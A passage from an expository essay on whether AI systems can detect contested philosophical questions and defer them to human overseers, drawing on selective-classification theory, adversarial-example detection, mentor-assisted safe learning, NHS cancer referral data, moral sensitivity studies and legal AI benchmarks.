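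The same numbers apply to recognizing a philosophical question. Suppose a purchasing agent makes 1,000 kinds of decisions, one of which rests on a contested question, and it can learn which one only from its owner's replies. If the owner tolerates no misses, the agent may have to ask about all 999 ordinary kinds. An agent that never asks misses once, but that miss could mean a lost shipment or, in a hospital's system, a patient's death.

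Sayedi and colleagues show that with 1,000 hypotheses, allowing a learner one mistake reduces the maximum number of declines from 999 to about 45, and allowing two reduces it to 30. The learner follows the majority of the hypotheses that still fit the data when few of them disagree, and declines only when many do. Choosing how many must disagree resembles choosing how many philosophers must hold a theory before it counts as serious. With a higher threshold, the system asks less often but risks more mistakes.

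But this trade-off assumes that the learner finds out about its mistakes. Sayedi and colleagues assume that it sees the correct answer after every input. Li and colleagues let it see the answer only when it declines to answer, which is closer to what happens with a hidden commitment. A grant-maker who leaves hens off the list is never told that she has made her one allowed mistake, so she can repeat it every year.

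The bar owner also assumes that the true hypothesis is on his list. If there is a second instigator among the six regulars who stayed home, all 24 surviving hypotheses may predict no fight, and the owner will be certain of a wrong answer. Similarly, a system will go ahead with a plan that is acceptable under all its listed theories, even if the correct theory isn't listed.

### Detecting an altered picture and labeling it

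An *adversarial example* is an input, usually a picture, that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier (a program that assigns labels) mislabel it. Classifiers that resist such alterations are hard to build, so many researchers tried to build detectors, which may refuse to label a suspicious picture. This approach is based on the assumption that noticing a problem is easier than solving it, just as recognizing a philosophical question is supposed to be easier than answering it.

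Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a detector that works up to some distance can be used to build a classifier that works up to half that distance. "Distance" measures how much someone has altered the picture. A detector works on a picture up to distance *d* if it labels the original correctly and, for every altered version within *d*, either gives the correct label or refuses. The classifier then has two steps:

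1. Run the detector on the picture, and if it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it refuses, search all the pictures within *d*/2 of this one for any that the detector accepts, and use the label it gives that picture.

Suppose someone has altered a picture of a cat by at most *d*/2. The search will find a picture the detector accepts, because the original is within range and the detector accepts it. The picture it finds is within *d*/2 of the altered one, and therefore within *d* of the original. At that distance the detector either rejects a picture or labels it "cat," and it accepted this one, so the label is "cat."

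Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender repeats every digit three times, so only 000 and 111 are valid. A receiver can detect one or two wrong digits, because it takes three to turn one valid message into the other. The receiver can also correct one wrong digit by choosing the nearest valid message, for instance by reading 010 as 000.

The reverse also holds, since a classifier that works up to *d*/2 gives a detector that works up to *d*. Apart from speed and the factor of two, the tasks are therefore equally hard. Tramèr used this equivalence to check 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied a classifier far better than any that existed. One detector supposedly achieved 75 percent accuracy against alterations up to a distance of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75 percent accuracy up to 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30 percent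 accuracy. Detection had looked easy partly because most of the developers had tested their detectors only against a fixed set of attacks. Other researchers later defeated many of the detectors with stronger attacks.

The classifier in Tramèr's proof is extremely slow, though. A color picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If each can change by up to four steps in either direction, the classifier has to search 9 to the power of 3,072 pictures, which is a number with more than 2,900 digits. So a detector might work in a split second even though nobody could ever extract the labels from it, just as a quick test can show that a number is composite without revealing its factors.

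Tramèr replies that resistance to these attacks seems limited by the number of training examples, not by computing power, and that his construction needs no extra examples. How well this reply applies to philosophy depends on what people lack. If they mainly lack time to think, recognizing may in practice be easier than answering. If they lack something that more searching would not supply, a good recognizer is more likely to contain most of what it takes to answer.

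The construction also needs an original picture with a correct label, and a contested decision is usually not a slightly altered version of an uncontested one. Suppose the purchasing agent flags the rebate from the supplier whose forecasts are 90 percent accurate, and we look for similar offers it wouldn't flag. All the theories recommend claiming the rebate if a supplier's forecasts are no better than chance, and declining it if a supplier will base its forecast on a policy the firm has yet to set. Both offers resemble the flagged one, but they call for opposite acts, and neither is the original. So someone could have an excellent recognizer of contested questions and still be unable to get answers from it this way.

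### Asking for help before a disaster

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied catastrophes, by which they mean any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error. At each step, an agent either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what he would do. The agent's payoff for the step is its chance of avoiding catastrophe, and its overall score is the product of these chances. An agent with a 99.9 percent chance of getting through each step therefore has only a 37 percent chance of getting through 1,000. The agent never sees its payoffs, because in real life we learn whether a disaster happened, not how likely it was.

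Plaut and colleagues want the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe to approach the mentor's as the number of steps grows, while the agent asks for help on a shrinking share of the steps. They first prove that this is impossible in general. For example, suppose the possible situations lie on a line divided into 30,000 sections, each with its own right action, and a wrong action carries an average 1 in 120,000 risk of catastrophe. An agent that takes a million steps and asks 1,000 questions learns the right action in at most 1,000 sections. It has to guess in the rest, so it acts wrongly about 485,000 times. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is then about 2 percent, even if the mentor never causes one.

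They then prove that an agent can succeed under certain assumptions:

- The mentor follows a fixed policy that belongs to a known family, and the family is simple enough for an agent to learn in settings without catastrophes.
- What the mentor would do in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. The extra risk is at most proportional to the distance between the two. Plaut and colleagues call this *local generalization*.
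- The agent can tell how far a new situation is from those it has asked about.

The agent mostly follows its best guess at the mentor's policy and occasionally asks the mentor for help at random, which keeps its mistakes rare. It also asks if the mentor has never taken the planned action in a similar situation, which keeps the harm from each mistake small.

Without local generalization, the result fails even for a very simple family of policies. Suppose the mentor acts differently only in one narrow range of situations, and a single wrong act there is fatal. An agent that asks the mentor less and less often will almost certainly not have asked about that range before it has to act there. This is the same problem as the one positive input among 1,000.

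Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues later extended the result in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), proving that an agent can also come close to the mentor in ordinary reward, even if some of its actions are irreversible and it never sees the same situation twice. But it may need to ask many questions. Ignoring constant factors, their upper limit for a million steps is about 32,000 questions if one number describes each situation, and about 530,000 if ten numbers do. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026), the agent hands control to a mentor when the value it expects falls too low. It needs the mentor for safety on only a constant number of steps, however long it runs, though it also spends some steps watching the mentor to learn.

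These results are the most encouraging in this section for the plan to hand questions over. The agent avoids disasters almost as well as its mentor without understanding why any action is dangerous, because it detects when a situation is unfamiliar. The agent's behavior doesn't depend on the payoffs, so the guarantee of Plaut and colleagues holds at once for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. We could therefore let each rival theory supply its own payoffs. Dworkin would count treating the woman with dementia against her directive as the irreparable harm, and Dresser would count letting her die. The agent would do nearly as well as its mentor by both standards, without choosing between them.

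However, the agent would do no better than its mentor. If the mentor is an ethics committee that always follows directives, by Dresser's standard the agent will let almost as many patients die wrongly as the committee would. Plaut and colleagues think that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if there isn't one, "perhaps it is better to avoid the application altogether."

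The agent also needs a measure of distance that reflects the differences that matter. Plaut and colleagues say in the 2025 paper that detecting unfamiliar situations is "far from trivial," and give the example of X-rays. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry similar risks of cancer. But if the risk jumped at 3 mm, a measure based only on size would still place the two spots close together, while a better one would place them far apart.

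Philosophical theories often draw sharp lines of this kind. Suppose one patient signed her advance directive the day before she lost the ability to decide, and another signed hers the day after. On Dworkin's view only the first directive has authority, but the two patients would be nearly identical on a similarity measure based on age, diagnosis and dates. A system that used this measure and had asked about one patient would then decide the other's case without asking. To prevent this, its developers would have to know in advance that the line matters.

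### Being unsure and facing a contested question

Chow's rule, the learner that is never wrong and Tramèr's classifier all apply to problems where each input has a correct answer that someone can eventually check. When the purchasing agent asks its owner about the rebate, she may tell it to decline. Her reply doesn't refute causal decision theory, so an agent that rules out only refuted theories will keep asking her about every such offer. The agent could instead treat her reply as the truth and rule out causal theory, but then it would stop asking and stop reporting the dispute, although philosophers would disagree as much as before. Plaut and colleagues' model avoids part of this problem because its agent only has to learn what a mentor would do.

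A deeper difference is that these methods respond to uncertainty about an answer, whereas a contested question is one on which informed people disagree. A system can be confident about a contested question. A routine that treats the contents of the lot as fixed calculates that claiming the rebate is exactly $1,000 better. Since nothing in the calculation is uncertain, under Chow's rule it should go ahead without asking. The same system can be very unsure about an ordinary question, such as whether a shipment will arrive by Friday. If it asks its owner, she needs a tracking number to answer.

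Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions and is less than 95 percent sure about 100 of them for ordinary reasons. Another 20 rest on contested philosophical questions, but the agent is less than 95 percent sure about only four of those. If it defers to its owner whenever it falls below 95 percent, she receives 104 decisions, and the agent makes the other 16 contested ones itself. Raising the threshold to 99 percent would send her more ordinary decisions, such as those about late shipments, but it wouldn't catch the contested decisions about which the agent is certain.

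For ordinary questions, developers can correct overconfidence by comparing a system's confidence with its results. If shipments that it was 95 percent sure about arrive on time only 80 percent of the time, they can adjust it. They have no comparable results for *w*, or for whether a directive binds a patient who has forgotten it. (How confident language models actually are on such questions is a matter for experiments.)

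A better approach is to apply Chow's reasoning instead to whether the decision rests on a contested question at all. Suppose a miss has a loss of 1 and a false alarm has a loss of 0.05. If *p* is the probability that the decision rests on a contested question, staying silent has an expected loss of *p*, and flagging has an expected loss of 0.05 × (1 − *p*). The system should therefore flag the decision when *p* is above roughly 5 percent. It could then estimate a probability near 1 that claiming the rebate is right and still ask its owner, because it also estimates a probability near 1 that informed people dispute this. The two estimates are separate, and developers can check the second against the published literature.

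This works for listed questions. For the others, the developers would have to label the training examples themselves, and they would label a decision as ordinary whenever they missed its hidden commitment. A system trained in 1968 on decisions like the supplier's offer would have learned to classify them as raising no philosophical question, and its estimates would have matched its developers' labels perfectly.

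## Comparison with doctors who refer patients to specialists

Medicine has long relied on people who recognize problems they can't solve. A general practitioner (GP), the family doctor patients see first, can't remove a tumor and often can't tell what is wrong with a patient. Patients in England still depend on her judgment, because outside emergencies they need a GP's referral to see a hospital specialist, as *The effect of local hospital waiting times on GP referrals* explains.

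If a general practitioner (GP) can safely refer patients whose illnesses she can neither treat nor name, perhaps an AI system can do the same with philosophical questions. Cancer is a good test of the comparison because the National Health Service (NHS) counts both the patients GPs refer urgently and the cancers doctors later treat.

### Referring an illness without naming it

A GP starts from lists of warning signs. The main list for cancer is *Suspected cancer* (2015, last updated in April 2026), published by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidance for the NHS. It arranges the signs by type of cancer and by symptom, so the GP can begin with whatever the patient tells her. For example, she should urgently refer anyone aged 40 or over who has jaundice or coughs up blood for no known reason. The jaundice may come from a gallstone and the blood from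 an infection, but she can leave it to the hospital to find the cause.

A GP doesn't always have to guess which organ is affected, either. Some clinics take people with vague symptoms, such as unexplained weight loss. According to NHS England's *Cancer Waiting Time Statistics* (2025), 4,883 people who went to such clinics found out in July 2025 whether they had cancer, and 115 of them did. A GP who refers a patient to one of these clinics does only the sensing and leaves the matching to specialists.

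NICE generally recommends urgent referral when at least 3 percent of people with the same signs turn out to have cancer. Its earlier guidance rarely used a threshold below 5 percent, and its current guidance for children uses one below 3 percent but doesn't specify the figure. By Chow's kind of reasoning, a doctor who refers at 3 percent treats one missed cancer as about as bad as 32 needless referrals, because 97 people without cancer go to the hospital for every three who have it. NICE's committee agreed on 3 percent after considering the medical and financial drawbacks of referring more people, rather than by calculating it this way. NICE's *Stakeholder consultation comments table* describes the approach as consensus-based and pragmatic.

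The 3 percent threshold doesn't apply to simple tests that GPs routinely order themselves, such as blood tests and chest X-rays. An AI system could also have less disruptive options than interrupting its overseer, such as recording an assumption in a log for her to read later.

When a patient doesn't meet the threshold for referral, the GP can ask him to come back if his symptoms persist, which doctors call *safety-netting*. *Optimising GPs' communication of advice to facilitate patients' self-care and prompt follow-up* reports that most GP consultations end without a definitive diagnosis, and traces the term to Roger Neighbour, who used it in 1987. He proposed that a GP with a provisional diagnosis should ask herself what she expects to happen if she is right, how she will find out if she is wrong, and what she would do then. If she thinks a virus is causing a cough, she may expect it to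 clear up within three weeks and tell the patient to return if it doesn't, which lets the patient test her diagnosis at home.

How much safety-netting helps is uncertain. *Acceptability of text messages for safety netting patients with low-risk cancer symptoms* cites a review that found a lack of empirical evidence for it in cancer diagnosis. Safety-netting also fails if the patient doesn't hear or understand the advice.

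Since September 2025, the NHS has also encouraged GPs to think again when a patient comes a third time with the same symptom. NHS England's *Implementation of Jess's Rule* (2025) explains that the rule commemorates Jessica Brady, who died of cancer in 2020 at 27. In the five months before her death, she had 20 appointments with her GP practice, which did not find the cancer. A GP can tell when the rule applies mostly by counting visits, which takes no insight into the illness.

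After the hospital's tests, the specialist writes to the GP with the result. The GP therefore learns which of her suspicions were right, but the letters don't cover the patients she didn't refer.

### Many false alarms, and still many misses

NHS England's *Cancer Waiting Times, June 2026* (2026) gives provisional figures of 294,350 urgent referrals that month and a monthly average of 280,449 over the year to June, or nearly 3.4 million in total. In the July 2025 figures, 6 percent of the people referred had cancer and 93 percent did not, so about 15 people without cancer were tested for each person who had it. The 6 percent is higher than NICE's threshold because the threshold is the lowest risk that qualifies a patient for referral, and many of those referred have more worrying signs.

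NHS England reports that 55.6 percent of people who began cancer treatment in the year to March 2023 had come through an urgent referral, up from 42.3 percent in the year to March 2010. Over the same period, urgent referrals rose from 1,730 to 5,071 per 100,000 people, and the share that turned out to be cancer fell from 10.8 to 6.0 percent. Multiplying these figures gives about 187 cancers found through urgent referral per 100,000 people in the earlier year and 304 in the later one.

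The 3,341 extra referrals came with about 117 extra cancers, or 3.5 percent. That is close to the 3 percent that NICE considers worthwhile, so the expansion was reasonable by that standard. The true rate was probably somewhat lower, because the population also grew older and some of the extra cancers would have been found by this route anyway.

The other 44 percent are not all mistakes by GPs, since screening finds some cancers before the patient has symptoms. But Cancer Research UK's *Cancer in the UK 2026* (2026) estimates that around one in five cancers are still diagnosed in an emergency, for instance after a visit to a hospital's emergency department. *Transforming post pandemic cancer services* puts this share at 24 percent in 2006 and 19 percent in 2016. It seems to have changed little since 2016, although the NHS now checks more than twice as many people for cancer as it did a decade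 ago. In one group of 3,298 patients diagnosed in an emergency, 41 percent had already seen a GP at least three times, according to *The Shared Safety Net Action Plan (SSNAP)*.

The route works best when the signs are easy to see. In the year to March 2023 it accounted for 67.4 percent of skin cancers, 28.0 percent of lung cancers and 2.8 percent of brain tumors and similar cancers. A patient can point to a changing mole, whereas a brain tumor may begin with headaches, and most headaches are harmless. (GPs can also send people straight for a brain scan, so they don't miss everyone in the other 97 percent.)

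### Rare diseases, where the doctor has no pattern to match

Every GP knows that cancer exists and can look up its signs. Rare diseases are harder to recognize, because researchers have identified more than 6,000 and no GP can remember the signs of them all. In *Time to diagnosis and determinants of diagnostic delays*, Faye, Crocione and colleagues (2024) studied 6,507 people in 41 European countries who had answered the Rare Barometer, a survey run by the patients' organization EURORDIS. Each had a rare disease or was closely related to someone who did.

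On average, 4.7 years passed between the first symptoms and a confirmed diagnosis. A minority of very long searches raised this average. Half of the patients had a diagnosis within about nine months, but a quarter waited more than five years. Patients first saw a doctor about five months after their symptoms began, on average, and the remaining 4.3 years came after that visit. More than a fifth consulted at least eight health professionals.

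About 73 percent of patients reported at least one misdiagnosis, which Faye and colleagues define to include cases where doctors neglected the symptoms or thought them psychological. The median time to diagnosis was 1.3 years for these patients and 0.2 years for the rest. A wrong diagnosis can end the search, just as a purchasing agent has no reason to look further once it classifies the supplier's offer as a pricing problem. But part of the gap may exist because a longer search gives doctors more chances to be wrong.

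In the survey, diseases that affect fewer than one person in 100,000 did not take detectably longer to diagnose than more common rare diseases. This makes sense if GPs don't know the typical symptoms of either. Patients whose symptoms began suddenly and needed urgent care were diagnosed sooner, so an alarming symptom may partly make up for the doctor's lack of knowledge.

The delays also have causes other than failure to recognize, such as waiting lists and limited access to genetic tests. The survey recruited many of its respondents through patients' organizations and Facebook, and the analysis left out everyone who still had no diagnosis, so the average delay could be too high or too low. A study of 7,909 patients in southern Italy, *Diagnostic delay in rare diseases in the Campania region*, found a shorter mean delay of 3.4 years, but 46 percent of its patients waited more than a year,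 close to the 48 percent in the European survey.

A decision that depends on a listed question is like a common cancer with familiar signs. A decision that depends on an unlisted question is a harder case than a rare disease, because every disease in the survey had a name and specialists who knew it.

### What a stream of flags does to an overseer

The same tradeoff between false alarms and misses applies to an AI system that defers. Suppose it makes 10,000 decisions, of which 100 rest on an important contested question. It catches 95 percent of those and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 9,900. It then raises 95 correct flags and 495 false ones, so only about 16 percent of its 590 flags are correct, even though it seems very accurate at recognizing such questions.

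The result depends heavily on how rare the important questions are. If only ten of the 10,000 decisions rested on an important question, the same recognizer would flag about 509 decisions, and fewer than 2 percent of those flags would be correct. GPs avoid much of this problem because people come to them with a complaint. A system that examines every decision it makes is more like a doctor who tests everyone, with or without symptoms.

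The overseer also has limited time. If she needs half an hour for each flag, 590 flags take 295 hours, or more than seven working weeks. Suppose she can spare 100 hours, which is enough for 200 flags, and picks them at random. The table shows what happens with recognizers of different accuracy when 100 of the 10,000 decisions rest on an important contested question:

| Contested decisions caught | Other decisions wrongly flagged | Flags | Share that are sound | Misses | Sound flags she reviews |
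|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 590 | 16% | 5 | 32 |
| 99% | 20% | 2,079 | 5% | 1 | 10 |
| 95% | 1% | 194 | 49% | 5 | 95 |
| 80% | 1% | 179 | 45% | 20 | 80 |

The recognizer that misses only one question is the worst of the four for this overseer, because its false alarms keep her from seeing nearly all of its correct flags. The one that misses 20 is much better. With the original recognizer, she never sees 63 of the correct flags. If the system goes ahead without her review, those 63 are as bad as misses. If it waits, 390 decisions are on hold, most of them unnecessarily.

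She could instead review all 590 flags in the same time by spending ten minutes on each. This would help unless haste made her dismiss about two thirds of the sound ones. That could happen, since she would see five false alarms for each sound flag and might come to expect false alarms. She could also start with the most important flags if the system can rank them, though ranking may itself take philosophical judgment.

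Doctors handle a similar problem by adding a cheap test. For many patients with bowel symptoms, NICE recommends a stool test that helps the GP decide whom to refer. If a second check on the 590 flags kept 90 percent of the sound ones and 20 percent of the false ones, about 185 flags would remain, 86 of them sound, and the overseer could review them all. For philosophical questions, the check might require each flag to name two serious theories that conflict, though it would then throw out some correct flags that name none. Cancer referral criteria similarly miss some patients with vague symptoms. According to *Urgent Direct Access to Diagnostic Services for General Practitioners*, more than one in five cancer diagnoses are made on non-urgent routes, usually because the symptoms didn't fit the criteria for an urgent one.

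False alarms in medicine also take up scanners and specialists' time that real cases need. In June 2026, only 69.9 percent of cancer patients began treatment within 62 days of an urgent referral or similar starting point, against a standard of 85 percent. More false alarms are not the only cause, but Cancer Research UK says services need more staff and equipment to keep up with the record number of referrals. So even if each needless deferral does less harm than acting on a wrong answer, this may not hold for all deferrals together, because each needless one delays the others.

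Hospitals do have one advantage over the overseer, in that they can clear most false alarms fairly quickly. NHS England says early tests can often rule cancer out, while confirming it may take several more. A flag that names two conflicting theories takes longer to dismiss, because the overseer still has to judge whether enough depends on the conflict.

### What makes referral work

Referral works for cancer partly because the specialist can find out the answer. A tissue sample shows whether a tumor is malignant, whatever the specialist's training or opinions. In July 2025, about 99 percent of urgent referrals ended with cancer either diagnosed or ruled out. If the purchasing agent sent the supplier's offer to a panel of decision theorists, the panel would probably argue at length and return two answers.

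The NHS can also roughly count the cancers its GPs miss, because hospitals record everyone who starts cancer treatment, however they got there. These records show that about 56 percent came by urgent referral. A cancer that a GP overlooks usually grows until someone finds it, but a hidden commitment doesn't, so the overseer in the flag example has no independent count of all 100 contested decisions that would show the system catches 95 percent of them.

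Bodies change slowly, so a list of warning signs stays useful for a long time. NICE's main criteria for referring people with suspected lung cancer date from 2015 and remain in the 2026 version. The decisions AI systems make could change much faster. Purchasing manuals didn't need to cover Newcomb's problem until suppliers could predict what a buyer's software would do, and other new products may raise questions that no list includes.

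Above all, the GP has a patient who feels that something is wrong. Safety-netting works only because patients keep going back, as Jessica Brady did. Philosophical mistakes sometimes produce a similar symptom. The owner of an agent that always claims the rebate may wonder why her firm keeps getting ordinary parts when its competitors get premium ones. The woman with dementia may reach for the medicine that her directive refuses, and a nurse may object. But the hens can't complain that their project ranks last, and the people who gain from the ranking have no reason to. Only someone who already thinks that hens matter is likely to raise the question.

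### Sending the choice to the person entitled to make it

A referral can be worthwhile even if the specialists disagree. Suppose a man has slow-growing prostate cancer, and a surgeon recommends removing it while another doctor recommends watching it. They may agree about the odds and still not know how much he minds the risk of incontinence compared with the risk that the cancer will spread. The referral lets him make the choice himself. NICE's cancer guidance starts from the patient's right to make informed decisions about their care, and NHS England's letter on Jess's Rule describes the patient as "an expert in their own body."

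On this view, the purchasing agent should ask its owner about the rebate because the money is hers, whether or not she knows any decision theory. So a system can defer to an overseer who can't answer the question, but it still has to notice the question.

The reply is strongest when the consequences fall mainly on the person who chooses. A grant-maker's donors may be entitled to decide how to spend their money, but if equal suffering counts equally, their decision doesn't make it acceptable to ignore the hens. Asking the donors is better than leaving the choice to a spreadsheet, because donors can give reasons and answer criticism, but the hens still have no say in the decision.

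The dispute over the advance directive is partly about who is entitled to choose. Dworkin would give the authority to the woman who signed it, and Dresser would give priority to the patient who is there now. A hospital that wants to pass the decision to the right person has to side with Dworkin or Dresser first, or else give the decision to an ethics committee, whose authority comes from the hospital and not from the signer or the patient.

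An overseer's shortage of time is also harder to fix when questions go to the overseer because they are entitled to decide them. The NHS can train more radiologists, because any competent one can read a scan. If the purchasing agent refers a choice to its owner because it is hers to make, she can hire people to clear the false alarms, but she still has to deal with the 95 sound flags herself.

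## Tests of noticing and judging in people and language models

The plan to hand questions over needs a system that recognizes philosophical questions well even though it answers them badly. If noticing a question and judging it are a single ability, such a system is unlikely to exist. If they are two abilities, it can exist, but developers might just as easily get one that judges well but notices little. Proof that the abilities are separate also wouldn't show that noticing takes less competence than judging.

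Psychologists have studied noticing and judging in people since the 1980s, mostly with moral issues in professional work. Computer scientists have more recently run similar tests on language models, with legal and moral cases.

### Dental students

The psychologist James Rest divided moral action into four components. Suppose a dentist is about to recommend an expensive crown to a patient who is worried about money. *Moral sensitivity* is noticing that the patient's finances and his understanding of the options bear on what she should recommend. *Moral judgment* is working out which recommendation is most justified. She also needs the motivation to put that recommendation ahead of her fee, and the character to carry it out.

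*Taking the First Step Toward a Moral Action* (Jordan, 2007) reviews tests of moral sensitivity. One of the oldest is the Dental Ethical Sensitivity Test, in which dental students observe a conversation between a dentist and a patient, take the dentist's part, and explain what they would recommend and why. Raters then score whether each student recognized issues that experts had put into the conversation, such as whether the patient is competent to decide and whether he understands the state of his health.

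Researchers usually measure moral judgment with Rest's Defining Issues Test. It presents short dilemmas, such as whether a man may steal a drug that his dying wife needs, and asks people which considerations on a list matter most. Its best-known measure, the P score, tracks postconventional reasoning, which appeals to principles that could justify or criticize society's rules. Because the test supplies the considerations, it does not measure whether people would notice them on their own. A person can also rank the principles first and still choose the wrong act, so a high P score does not show that someone answers moral questions well.

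An early study gave both tests to dental students. Jordan reports a correlation of 0.51 between freshmen's scores, where 1 would mean that one score predicts the other perfectly and 0 that it doesn't help predict it. Among juniors the correlation was 0.24, too weak to distinguish from chance.

Di You and Muriel Bebeau ran a larger test in *The independence of James Rest's components of morality* (2013). They used records from 385 dental students in five year-groups, with a measure of each of Rest's four components. The students took the sensitivity test at the end of their third year. The original raters had disagreed too much about the sensitivity answers, so You and Bebeau had 120 randomly chosen portfolios scored again. The correlations among the measures ranged from −0.08 to 0.34. You and Bebeau concluded that the components are distinct and that competence in one does not predict competence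 in another.

The first conclusion is well supported, but the other is too strong. That range covers every pair of measures, so the correlation between sensitivity and judgment could be anywhere in it, and a correlation of 0.34 would mean that one weakly predicts the other. Noise in the tests also lowers the observed correlation. Suppose students who retook either test got scores that correlated at only 0.7 with their first ones. Two tests of the same ability would then correlate at about 0.7, and an observed correlation of 0.34 would point to an underlying one of nearly 0.5.

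You and Bebeau's article also cites a warning that scores in professional schools tend to bunch together, which weakens correlations further. Similarly, height predicts little about who scores most in a professional basketball league, because nearly all the players are tall. Dental schools admit people who have already done well at many things, so the same two tests might be more closely related in the general population. Even so, noticing and judging don't look like a single ability in these students, because it would take a lot of noise and bunching to reduce a perfect correlation to 0.34.

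Bebeau observes in *The defining issues test and the four component model* that most research on how professional education affects ethical development measures only moral judgment. Those studies could not have shown whether noticing a moral question is easier than judging it.

### What people notice without a hint

The students who took the dental test knew that it measured their ethical sensitivity. This made the test easier, because people who know that a conversation contains ethical issues will look for them. Jordan reports that participants in three of seven such tests knew that the researchers were interested in ethics or something close to it, and that participants in the other four didn't.

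Rebecca Ann Lind and colleagues tested whether people notice ethical issues without being prompted. They showed people a television news story about a hit-and-run accident and then interviewed them, supposedly about their opinions of TV news. The interviewers asked open questions and did not mention ethics. On average, viewers brought up about five of the story's ten general features, 3.6 of the 11 ethical issues in how the station had reported it, 1.9 of the 11 consequences of those issues, and 1.7 of the six groups of people affected. None of the viewers knew that the interviewers were interested in ethics, so the study can't show how many more ethical issues they would have raised if asked for them.

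People don't reliably get better at noticing moral issues as they gain professional skill. In another study that Jordan reviews, researchers gave medical students in their first three years a case, such as a depressed patient who discovers that he has cancer, and asked them to list all its ethical issues. Each year's students listed more technical medical issues than the year below. But the second-years listed the most ethical issues, and the third-years did no better than the first-years. Dental juniors, however, scored higher than freshmen on the dental test. The difference may depend on what each school teaches, though neither comparison followed the same students over time.

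In a third study, people who gather information about their firms' competitors read a business scenario and listed the issues that the main character would think important. They were more likely to mention ethical or legal issues when the possible consequences were larger, and when they perceived more social consensus about the matter. Including words such as "integrity" and "misrepresentation" in the scenario made no significant difference.

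The result about consensus counts against the idea that recognizing a philosophical question is easier than answering it. If people mostly notice moral issues that society has settled, they will tend to miss the contested ones, which an AI system should defer. However, the study was about business conduct and didn't compare settled moral questions with disputed ones.

### Seeing one's own mistakes

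In 1999 the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning proposed that doing a task well and noticing that one has done it badly often require the same skill. Someone who doesn't know the rules of grammar writes faulty sentences and, for the same reason, can't see the faults. In their experiments, the students who did worst on tests of humor, logic and grammar greatly overestimated their rank, while the best students somewhat underestimated theirs. If philosophy works the same way, someone who is terrible at it will also be terrible at noticing when their philosophical judgment has failed.

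But the pattern can appear even if good and bad students know equally little about their own performance. Suppose that 100 students take a test and all guess that they did better than 65 percent of the class. The bottom quarter did better than about 12 percent on average, so they overestimate themselves by more than 50 points. The top quarter did better than about 87 percent, so they underestimate themselves by more than 20. The graph would look much like Kruger and Dunning's.

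Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski argued in 2020 that the effect is mostly an artifact of this sort. Most people think they are better than average, and because their estimates are only loosely tied to their scores, people with extreme scores usually give less extreme estimates. Gignac and Zajenkowski proposed testing instead whether low scorers' estimates scatter more widely around the general trend than high scorers' do, as they should if low scorers really judge themselves less accurately. They found little sign of this when they compared people's intelligence scores with their estimates of their own intelligence.

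Their criticism removes a reason to think that people who are bad at a task are especially unaware of it. It doesn't show that those people see their faults clearly, since everyone in the example with 100 students is equally unaware. And the asymmetry doesn't require anyone to assess himself. A person with poor grammar can know he should send his letters to an editor without being able to find a single mistake in them. This would fail only if he sent just the letters that looked wrong to him.

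### Spotting a legal issue and deciding it

American law schools teach students to analyze a case by identifying the issue, recalling the rule that governs it, applying the rule to the facts, and reaching a conclusion. *LegalBench* (2023), a collection of 162 tests for language models, grades issue spotting separately from reaching conclusions. Seventeen of the tests cover issue spotting, and 16 of those use posts from an online legal advice forum. The model reads a post and answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether the post concerns public benefits.

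The scores below are averages for four of the 20 models in the original evaluation. On the yes-or-no tests, a model that always gave the same answer would get about 50.

| Model (2023) | Spotting issues | Reaching conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82.9 | 89.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 60.9 | 78.0 |
| Claude-1 | 58.1 | 79.5 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 66.0 | 63.3 |

Three of these models did better at conclusions than at spotting issues, but this seems to be weak evidence against the asymmetry because the prompts for conclusions contain the legal rule. In one example, the prompt explains that one body of law governs sales of movable things and another governs services and real estate, and the model has to choose which covers a contract for Alice's bike. Whoever wrote the prompt has already picked out the question and supplied most of the answer. The prompts for spotting issues also help the model by naming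 the area of law, so they test whether it can match facts to that area, not whether it can notice an issue unprompted. The two sets of tests also use different facts.

GPT-4 spotted issues better in some areas of law than in others, scoring above 95 percent on immigration, traffic and estates but only 70.6 percent on torts, which are civil wrongs such as negligence. A post about immigration will probably mention a visa or a border, whereas a tort can involve a dog, a ladder or a badly written reference. LegalBench also includes only questions with objectively correct answers, so it excludes contested ones.

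These scores are three years old, and far better models exist now, but the benchmark is still in use. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on continually training advanced models, lists it with 11,599 issue-spotting items and 2,227 items for reaching conclusions.

Newer legal tests make the model find the issues itself. In *LexIssue*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 430 Chinese civil cases in which legal experts had marked 1,303 disputed issues, about three per case. A model reads each side's claims and has to state the issues in dispute. In one example, a buyer says that a defective freezer caused her losses, and the seller denies that it was defective, that it caused the losses and that he was at fault.

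Xie and colleagues also built a catalog of 441 issues that commonly arise in 27 kinds of lawsuit. Models consistently did better when a program retrieved relevant entries from the catalog. Putting legal knowledge directly into the prompt was unreliable and sometimes made the models perform worse. The retrieval result is encouraging for recognition by testimony, since the right entry from a good catalog helps a model identify what a case is about.

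The test is easier in an important respect than the one the purchasing agent faces, because the seller has already objected, while a plan with a hidden commitment comes with no statement from the other side.

### Training that improves one and harms the other

Lee, On and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, come closer to comparing noticing and judging on the same cases. They turned 24,406 Korean court judgments into trees of issues. In one case, a family claims on a life insurance policy. The claim depends on whether the death was an accident as the contract defines it, which depends on whether the cause was external, such as choking, rather than an existing illness. A model reads the facts, predicts what the court ordered, and explains its reasoning.

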